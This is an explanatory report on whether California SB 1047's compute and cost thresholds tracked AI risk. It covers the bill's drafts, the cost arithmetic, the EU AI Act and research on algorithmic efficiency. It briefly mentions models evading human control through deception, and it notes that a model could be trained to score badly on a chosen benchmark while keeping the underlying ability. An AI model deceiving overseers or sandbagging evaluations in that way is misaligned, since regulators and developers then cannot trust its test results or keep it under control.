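# Did SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds track the risk of AI models?

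## What the thresholds were and what they were meant to measure

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 proposal to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed the final text in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so it never took effect.

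SB 1047's safety duties applied only to some AI models, depending on how much computation was used to train them and how much that computation cost. Much of the debate over the bill was about whether these measures had anything to do with danger. Critics said they measured a model's size rather than its risk. Supporters mostly conceded that the measures were crude, but argued that a law needs some way to pick out the models worth checking before anyone knows what those models can do.

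### The definition of a covered model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, used the term "covered model" for a model it regulated. A newly trained model qualified if its developer used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train it and the cost of that computing exceeded $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from the average market prices of cloud compute (computing power rented from a data centre) at the start of training, and the result had to be "reasonably assessed". A developer therefore had to use market prices even if it owned its chips or had negotiated a discount, and salaries did not count. The $100 million threshold would have risen with California inflation from 2026, and a state agency could have reset the number of operations from 2027.

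A model could also become a covered model through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Below that level, responsibility stayed with the original developer, whose duties extended to "covered model derivatives" such as plain copies and copies combined with other software. The final wording left a gap, because a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less met neither the definition of a covered model nor, on a literal reading, that of a derivative.

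The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, considered the fine-tuning threshold less sound than the main one. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. That is about 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens, or 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, after which OpenAI's own guidance said a model's behaviour begins to change. The committee warned that the leak might be unreliable, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. A person could change how a model behaves with a tiny fraction of the compute that the bill treated as significant.

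The bill targeted a narrow set of severe harms, which it called "critical harms." These included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, and if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from other software to which the model made no material contribution.

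Biased hiring decisions and fake images are not on this list, so a model could do a lot of ordinary damage and still pose little risk in the bill's sense. The definition is also partly circular. A critical harm legally had to come from a covered model or a derivative of one, so no model below the thresholds could cause a critical harm. To ask whether the thresholds tracked risk, we have to drop that condition and use "critical harm" for the listed kinds of harm, whatever model causes them.

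Before training a model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, make a full shutdown possible, and write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. From 2026, it also needed a yearly outside audit. The Attorney General could sue, and the most serious violations carried civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for repeat violations.

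### From operations to danger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which computers perform them. Most are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, called floating-point operations, and the usual unit, the FLOP, is one such operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

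California's threshold of 10^26 operations was a total for training a model, but people often mistook it for a speed. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press report published by KSL, described it as 10^26 operations per second, which no computer of the time came near. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a sense of scale using the Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s. At its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 would take roughly 10,000 such chips running at top speed for a year.

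There was no agreed rule for which operations to count. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning but otherwise did not specify which operations to count. The choice seemed to matter little in 2024, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case that Heim and Koessler knew of.

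Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so a compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for risk. This is based on the assumption that more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss makes it more capable, and more capability makes it riskier.

Loss measures the error in a model's predictions, such as which word comes next in a text it has not seen. Researchers have found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add training compute, together with more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These mathematical relationships between compute and loss are called scaling laws, and they are the best-supported step of the argument. But each curve applies to a particular way of training, and it assumes that data and parameters grow in suitable proportion. A developer short of good data reduces loss less with the same compute,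 and a developer with a better algorithm reaches the same loss with fewer operations. The loss developers can reach with 10^26 operations therefore changes over time.

The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers hold that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure with partial credit would show steady improvement. But according to the law journal article, all-or-nothing is often what matters, since a solution to a maths problem is either right or wrong. The same seems true of the harms in SB 1047. Weapon instructions that almost work are different from instructions that work, and a regulator cannot tell from a smooth loss curve when a model will go from producing one to producing the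 other. Developers can also raise a finished model's capabilities with comparatively little extra compute.

The link between capability and risk is the weakest of all. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps people repair software as well as attack it. The harm it does depends on who has access to it, what safeguards surround it, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure can do more harm. They accept that some models with high training compute pose minimal concern and that some with low compute could pose significant risks, and they call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks".

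They still support compute thresholds as an initial filter, used to select models for closer examination. The results of that examination then determine the safeguards. SB 1047 mostly worked this way. Developers whose models crossed the thresholds automatically took on security and shutdown duties, but the ban on release depended on the risk a model posed, regardless of its size. Because the duties began before training, the filter also had to use something developers could estimate in advance, which ruled out tests of the model itself.

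### Where 10^26 came from

Wiener took the number from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" focuses on capability (Federal Register, 2023). It covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

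A definition like that is hard to apply to a model that nobody has built yet. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for its reporting rules and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company that crossed the interim threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order did not explain how the 10^26 figure was derived. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on the day he took office, 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

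Y Combinator, which invests in young technology companies, objected that a fixed count of operations might not capture the capabilities or risks of future models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, and that developers had already tested the released models for highly hazardous capabilities.

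This is a decent argument against a much lower threshold, but a weaker one for 10^26 in particular. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that compute. A new model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have used several times more compute than any model developers had tested, and the bill still would not have covered it. The committee thought it possible, though unlikely, that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and "not unthinkable" that some later model at 10^25 could. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25.

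Orrick (2024), a law firm that advises technology companies, also found in July that no publicly disclosed model exceeded 10^26. The Associated Press reported in September that no publicly available model met the bill's test, though some companies had probably started to build one. All of these claims relied on public information and outside estimates. The committee's "tenth", for example, came from an investment firm's blog post about Meta's Llama 3 model. The claims show only that no model was officially known to have crossed 10^26 in mid-2024.

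### What 10^26 operations cost

At first the dollar figure only illustrated the number of operations. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told the press in February that a model at the threshold would cost over $100 million to train. The first draft had no cost threshold and relied partly on a test of capability. Wiener later made the $100 million a condition in its own right, because startups feared that the bill would catch them. Whether it changed anything depends on what 10^26 operations cost, and the conversion is short:

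chip-hours = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly price of one chip

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, well above the $100 million threshold.

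These inputs are round assumptions, and the bill specified no chip, utilisation or list of cloud prices. The only contemporary figure to compare them with is weak. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an anonymous forum post about the federal order, repeated a Twitter user's estimate of about 28 million H100-hours, or around $50 million. That implies a price of about $1.80 an hour, close to the $2 above, so the estimates differ mainly in the number of hours. To complete 10^26 operations in 28 million chip-hours, each chip would have to run at 10^15 operations a second without ever waiting, or at twice that speed for half of the time.

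A chip works faster when it stores each number with fewer digits, and going from 16 bits per number to 8 roughly doubles an H100's top speed. The bill counted operations regardless of their precision, so a developer who switched to 8 bits would perform the same 10^26 operations in about half the time and at about half the cost.

| Chip speed (operations per second) | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost of a 10^26 run | Smallest run that meets both tests |
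|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| 10^15 | 40% | $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $1.00 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

The break-even price is $1 per 10^18 operations, at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. While computing costs more than that, the compute threshold decides which models the law covers. Once it costs less, a model needs more than 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the cost threshold decides instead, and the number of operations needed keeps rising as prices fall. The starting assumptions give $1.39 per 10^18 operations, so a 28% price drop is enough to reach break-even. Raising utilisation from 40% to 56% would also be enough, since it brings the cost of a 10^26-operation run down to about $99 million. Prices would have to fall further before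 the cost threshold mattered for fine-tuning, because on the same assumptions 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, four times the $10 million that the rule required.

In the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, opponents Chilson, Stout, Nelson and colleagues (2024) objected early on that the cost of a training run is not always straightforward to determine. They added that a company could train a model above the cost threshold and stay regulated, while a competitor that trained one six months later, at lower prices, would not be covered. They gave no price data for those six months, and a fall of more than a quarter in half a year is a lot to assume. But falling prices could have this effect, because the bill fixed a model's cost at the start of training. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, granted that one now had to know the market price of compute to know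 the exact threshold, but treated this as a slight complication. That was true for very large runs, since a run of 10^27 operations costs about $350 million even on the cheapest assumptions in the table. The uncertainty affected models within a few multiples of the threshold, which is also where the first covered models would have appeared.

### Missed models and needlessly covered models

A threshold can miss a dangerous model that falls below it, so that nobody has to check the model. It can also needlessly cover a model that poses little risk of critical harm, whose developer must then go through the testing and audits. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised the second problem when he asked, in a remark that the Associated Press quoted, what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model trained with 10^26 operations. The bill would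 not have banned such a model, but it would have imposed these requirements on its developer.

Lowering a threshold covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and raising it excludes more of both. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, adding the cost threshold could only reduce the number of models the law covered. It would exclude some harmless models and some dangerous ones, in proportions that depend on which models met the compute threshold but not the cost threshold.

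The compute threshold was meant to stand in for capability. The cost threshold, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, was meant to exclude models developed by small companies, so it measured what a developer could afford. Suppose two companies train identical models with slightly more than 10^26 operations, one at a market cost of $139 million and the other, a year later, at $69 million. The bill would have covered only the more expensive model, even though both would be equally capable of helping people do harm.

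The Assembly committee described a future in which falling prices would make the $100 million threshold convenient. Models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously while models at 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 were in use. Many of the 10^26 models would then cost too little to be covered by the law, without anyone having to act. The committee also described the opposite case, in which the cost of a 10^26 training run falls below $100 million and such models prove broadly capable of critical harm. The law would not cover the models trained for less than that amount until the legislature changed the threshold.

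The bill contained one small provision for models that the thresholds missed. A developer of a covered model could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an AI model they had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for doing so. This protection expressly included reports about models that were not covered. It was of little use at a company whose models all fell below the thresholds, because the bill did not count such a company as a "developer."

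## The first draft's capability tests and the case for a simple number

As Senator Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that used less compute but could perform about as well. It also exempted developers from most of their duties if they could rule out that a model was dangerous. The performance test and the exemption both came closer to measuring risk than the final thresholds did, but the legislature had removed them by early July.

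### Performance and hazard in the February text

The first draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" for the leading general-purpose models. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Another provision covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, presumably so that a developer could not avoid the law because of one low score.

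An amendment of 20 March reworded this equal-performance clause. The comparison was now with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and the date matters. As training methods improved, a model would need less compute each year to match the 2024 standard. The compute threshold would in effect have fallen by itself:

effective compute = operations used × efficiency relative to 2024

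A developer whose methods were twice as efficient as those of 2024 would have reached the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote in its April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, that some people had worried 10^26 would soon be inadequate, and that the clause was meant to keep powerful models covered as training methods improved.

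The words "in 2024" also appeared in the main 10^26 test, where they made little sense because, read literally, they limited it to models trained that year. The committee treated this as a drafting leftover, and the California Legislature's text of 8 April omitted them.

The clause measured general performance, though, and a model can do well on general benchmarks without being useful to someone building a weapon. The other provision addressed danger directly by letting a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the critical harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. The developer also had to rule out that the model was close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A capability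 counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

Developers had two chances to make this determination. Before training, they could make it if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had a positive determination. After training, they could test the model itself. In both cases they had to certify the result to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and a certification made before training was under penalty of perjury.

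Comparison with models outside the bill would have helped very few developers. A model covered by the equal-performance clause was, by definition, about as good as a 10^26 model, so it could hardly score below an uncovered model on every benchmark. The comparison could only help someone who planned to use 10^26 operations to train an unusually weak model. Comparison with a model that had already passed was more useful, because once one company had tested a model and found it safe, companies with weaker models could rely on that result. The company that first reached a new level of capability would have had to do the testing, which seems sensible.

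### Why the clauses went

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the definition in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition's complaint that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The coalition also said the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it equated size with risk, when a small model could be more dangerous than a large one.

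The committee agreed that the clause was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. The question is fair, because which of two models ranks higher can depend on the test. The February draft had at least referred to industry practice and standards organisations, but the March rewording dropped that reference. Still, the coalition's complaints conflict, because a fixed number becomes obsolete as training methods improve, and the equal-performance clause was the part of the bill that adjusted for that.

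The coalition argued that the safety determination created a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it but could not start training until it had made the determination. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine *whether* it could rule out hazardous capabilities. Most developers would probably find that they could not, and would then put safeguards in place and train the model anyway.

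On this point the text supports the committee. The California Legislature's amendments of 16 April made this even clearer by renaming the determination a "limited duty exemption" and making it optional. The coalition would have had a stronger case against a neighbouring provision, which barred developers without an exemption from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Under that provision, developers did have to forecast the risk of a model nobody had built, but it was also gone by July.

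*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an account by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reports that critics expected many models to pass 10^26 in the near future and feared that the equal-performance clause would gradually bring in smaller models. They were right about the clause, which would have covered a startup that matched the best models of 2024 for a few million dollars in some later year. Whether that is a flaw depends on the law's purpose, because the startup's model would be as capable as the expensive ones, but the startup would have much less money to spend on compliance.

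The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) removed the equal-performance clause and added the $100 million cost threshold. Wiener sided with the startups, saying the bill now left them "free to innovate without any new burdens". According to MultiState, some supporters of regulation argued that limiting the law to the largest and best-financed models weakened its original intent and would make it useful for less time.

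The bill's supporters had been describing it as a law about expensive models all along. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a campaign website, said that the bill covered 10^26 models "and other models with similar capabilities", and that these would cost over $100 million to train. That was a reasonable estimate for the 10^26 models, but it was never safe to assume for the others, because the clause was meant to cover models that reached the same performance with less compute. The June amendment made the campaign's description accurate by excluding the cheaper models.

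The exemption survived this amendment, with an easier standard. Developers no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, but only to give "reasonable assurance" that there was none. Under the text, this did not mean full or practical certainty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption in the amendments it prepared for a hearing on 18 June. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a list of the bill's versions, dates the next one to 20 June. The exemption had almost certainly gone by then, because the California Legislature's text of 3 July does not include it, even among the struck-out words.

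The Assembly committee gave two reasons. It repeated the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument, without mentioning the Senate committee's reply. It also argued that the bill assumed advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This seems to conflict with the committee's own view that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. Its solution was to let a state agency change the threshold for everyone, which would not help the developer of a harmless model if other models of that size were dangerous.

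A better objection to the exemption was that companies could certify their own models, and no official had to agree before it took effect. That could have justified adding a reviewer, but the committee removed the exemption altogether. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a LessWrong post, described the threshold and the exemption as the bill's two ways of targeting dangerous models. It called the removal sad because it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

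The industry coalition had complained that the bill equated size with risk. After the June amendments, size and cost alone determined whether a new model was covered, and a developer could no longer avoid coverage by showing that its model was harmless.

### The same training run under each version

Suppose a developer plans to train a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations. At the prices assumed earlier, this costs about $42 million.

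| Version | New models covered | Exit for a model without hazardous capability | The 3 × 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Positive safety determination | Covered if likely to perform like a 10^26 model |
| 20 March and 8 April | Over 10^26 operations, or performance similar to or greater than that of a 10^26 model of 2024 | Positive safety determination | Covered if likely to match the 2024 standard |
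| 16 April | As before | Limited duty exemption, now optional | As before |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Limited duty exemption on "reasonable assurance" | Not covered |
| 20 June to the final text | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | None | Not covered |

Under the spring versions, the developer had to estimate how its methods compared with those of 2024. If they were 3.3 times as efficient, the run was equivalent to about 10^26 operations in 2024, and the model was covered. If they were 1.5 times as efficient, the run was equivalent to 4.5 × 10^25, less than half the standard. But loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even then the model might score only a little lower on many benchmarks than one that met the standard, and the bill did not explain how close counted as "similar". A cautious developer would have assumed that its model was covered, so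 it would have secured the model, prepared for a shutdown and written a safety protocol before training and testing it. If the tests ruled out hazardous capabilities, most of the duties would have ended.

From 5 June, the developer only had to compare the training run's compute and cost with the bill's thresholds. The run was below both, so the model was not covered, even if it turned out better than every model of 2024. This made it certain whether the bill applied to the developer's model, but the state no longer had grounds to require testing.

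The answer changes if the developer spends the same 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning a covered model. The June 5 text set the threshold as a share of the original model's compute. MultiState quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that a company that changes your model with more than 25% of the compute you spent takes over responsibility for it. The run would have exceeded that share for an original trained with just over 10^26 operations, but not for one trained with 2 × 10^26. Later versions replaced the share with a fixed 3 × 10^25, which this run reaches exactly, and the final text added the $10 million cost condition, which it easily meets. Training a new model and fine-tuning a covered one would therefore have carried different legal duties, even with the same compute and budget. That difference is defensible because the fine-tuned model starts with the covered model's capabilities.

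### The defence of a crude number

Wiener explained the 10^26 figure to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a signal to begin testing. He said safety tests suggested that existing models did not have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might. On this account, 10^26 marks roughly the limit of the evidence from tested models rather than the point at which models become dangerous, which Wiener did not need to know.

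Heim and Koessler set out the practical argument in more detail, and Pistillo and co-authors make much the same case in the law journal article on compute thresholds. Training compute is easy to calculate. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^25 operations. Two engineers who know the parameter and token counts will get nearly the same answer, but they could easily disagree about whether the finished model "may come close" to a hazardous capability.

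A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. This matters for duties that only work if they begin early, such as security. Someone can steal a model during training, so requiring security only after seeing test results would be too late.

Outsiders can check the number too. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long. SB 1047 relied on this in its rules for computing clusters, which it defined as connected machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The bill required the cluster's operator to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model and assess whether the customer intended to train one. While the equal-performance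 clause was in the bill, the operator would also have had to guess how efficient the customer's methods were, which the customer would probably treat as a trade secret.

A compute threshold also discourages evasion, because a developer that stays below it by training for less time or with fewer parameters gets a weaker model if its methods are the same. Evading a benchmark threshold can be easier, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the chosen test while keeping the underlying ability. This advantage of compute depends on its link to capability, which better algorithms, distillation and extra inference compute all weaken.

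Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves out academics and small companies without anyone having to examine them. In a guide to the bill published that August, Mowshowitz wrote that the law would hardly apply to people who did not train a model costing $100 million, do fine-tuning costing $10 million or run a very large cluster, except perhaps for some whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. This gave small companies a certainty that the phrase "similar performance" could not have given them.

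### Measures that come closer to risk

Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is the most suitable initial filter for selecting models, though not the most accurate measure. The table compares it with the main alternatives.

| Measure | How well it tracks risk | When it is known | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Best in principle, because it combines capability with access, safeguards and likely misuse | Only roughly before training, better near release | No agreed method, especially for rare disasters |
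| Capability evaluation | Well, for the abilities tested | After training, or partway through | Tests can miss abilities that fine-tuning or better instructions bring out |
| Effective compute | Better than raw compute for general capability | As an estimate before training | No agreed measure of efficiency, and outsiders lack the data |
| Number of users | Tracks how widely a failure could spread | After release | One malicious user may be enough, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model |
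| Training compute | Loosely | Before training, with confirmation afterwards | Ignores efficiency, purpose and safeguards |

The more accurate measures of risk mostly become available later and cost more. A serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs specialists and access to the model, and the result may still be disputed. No state could run such tests on every model, so it has to choose which ones to test before it has any results, which is a good argument for an initial filter.

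The number of users fits SB 1047's purpose least well. It would be a sensible measure for a law about misinformation or consumer protection, where harm grows with reach. But a handful of people could cause a critical harm by using a model to make a weapon, and the company's user statistics wouldn't include a thief who copied the model.

Effective compute is the closest alternative to a fixed compute threshold, and the equal-performance clause was a rough legal version of it. The clause might have worked better with a named list of benchmarks and a state office to keep the list current. Developers would still have had to predict their scores before training, and some would have predicted wrongly, but the standard would have moved with the technology. The fixed threshold could be applied exactly, but it didn't account for changes in how capable a model could be trained with a given amount of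 compute.

The practical defence also justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A threshold of 10^25 operations is just as measurable as one of 10^26, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the number California chose. It does not show that a law should use compute alone, either. A legislature could use compute to select models before training and a capability test to add or exempt models afterwards. The strongest objection to testing is that it comes too late, but this does not apply to an exemption that a developer claims once the model exists.

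### Which duties depended on size alone

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should trigger scrutiny of a model but should not determine which safeguards are required. The duties in SB 1047's final text follow this principle only in part.

The ban on release tracked risk closely, since it depended on the risk a model posed and not on its size. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards also left room for judgement, because the safeguards had to be "appropriate", and a harmless model needs few. Even the cybersecurity rule, which applied to every covered model from the start, required protections suited to that model's risks.

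A model's size alone triggered the duties to prepare for a shutdown, publish a safety protocol and assess the model before release. The protocol and the assessment are mostly forms of scrutiny, so it makes sense for compute to trigger them. The shutdown requirement is a safeguard and goes further than Heim and Koessler's principle allows, but it has a practical reason, since a developer has to build the ability to shut the model down before anyone can test it.

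This excuse no longer applies once the tests are done. Under the June 5 text, a developer that tested a covered model thoroughly and found no hazardous capability could have claimed the exemption and avoided most of the duties. Under the final text, it still had to keep the shutdown capability, hire an outside auditor every year and reevaluate its safeguards. It also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance each year for as long as the model remained in use. The test results affected what the developer could release and which safeguards it needed, but the model remained covered whatever the results were.

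The European Union's AI Act deals with this problem differently. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks. The model keeps its classification unless the Commission accepts this argument. If it does, the developer no longer has the extra duties for systemic risk but keeps the ordinary ones for general-purpose models.

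The Commission can also add a model that falls below 10^25 if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The European law has counterparts to both provisions that California deleted, but the Commission makes the decisions that the February draft left to developers. This answers the objection to self-certification, but it requires Commission staff who can judge a technical argument from a company that knows far more about its own model.

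California's planned Frontier Model Division might have grown into that role, but the final bill dropped it as well. The bill left the Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board to write regulations and guidance, but gave them no power to exempt an individual model.

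## Cheaper training: algorithmic efficiency and DeepSeek-V3

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. The faster it improves, the sooner SB 1047's compute threshold would have gone out of date.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds like those in the federal order and the EU's AI Act would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere made the same case that month in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers.

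Her main evidence came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. She tracked each day's best model with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Over two years, the average score of these daily leaders rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Developers also submitted more and more large models that scored below the best small one. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

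These comparisons use parameter counts, but SB 1047 counted operations, which also depend on the amount of training text. Falcon has 22.5 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but if Llama-3 8B was trained on four times as many tokens, Falcon took only about 5.6 times as much compute to train. None of the models she compared was above California's threshold.

Leaderboard scores come from general tests, so they are weak evidence about critical harm, but they are relevant to the link between compute and capability. Hooker's data show that the capability a developer gets from a model of a given size can change a lot in two years. That is a problem for a fixed threshold, even if nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous.

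She gave several reasons for the change. Developers remove duplicates and junk from their training data, so a model learns as much from less text. They improve models after pre-training, for example by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Occasionally, someone invents a better architecture, the basic design of a model. Hooker thought current architectures were probably not final and a new one could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

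Hooker doubted that anyone could have picked the right threshold. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. A legislature needs to know what models will be able to do with several times or several hundred times today's compute, and small errors grow when predicting that far ahead. She acknowledged that some abilities are easier to predict, such as writing code, which had improved fairly regularly across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

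A threshold can also needlessly cover models for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Hooker pointed out that a multilingual model needs extra compute for each language it handles. A developer who adds twenty languages might therefore cross a threshold without making the model any more capable of the harms the law is meant to prevent.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them. They argued that an initial filter can tolerate some errors. But they accepted much of her premise, agreeing that efficiency gains gradually weaken the link between a particular threshold and a particular level of risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly this happens, which matters because a threshold that goes out of date in eighteen months is a much less reasonable basis for a law than one that takes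 ten years.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a standard scaling law, in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. In this model, a billion parameters in 2023 do the work of many more in 2012, and the size of the difference is the rate of progress. They fitted the equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each one predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The conversion to a yearly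 rate is:

yearly efficiency gain = 2^(12 ÷ months to halve)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Most people round this to 3, and the interval runs from about 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out improvements in fine-tuning and in how people use finished models.

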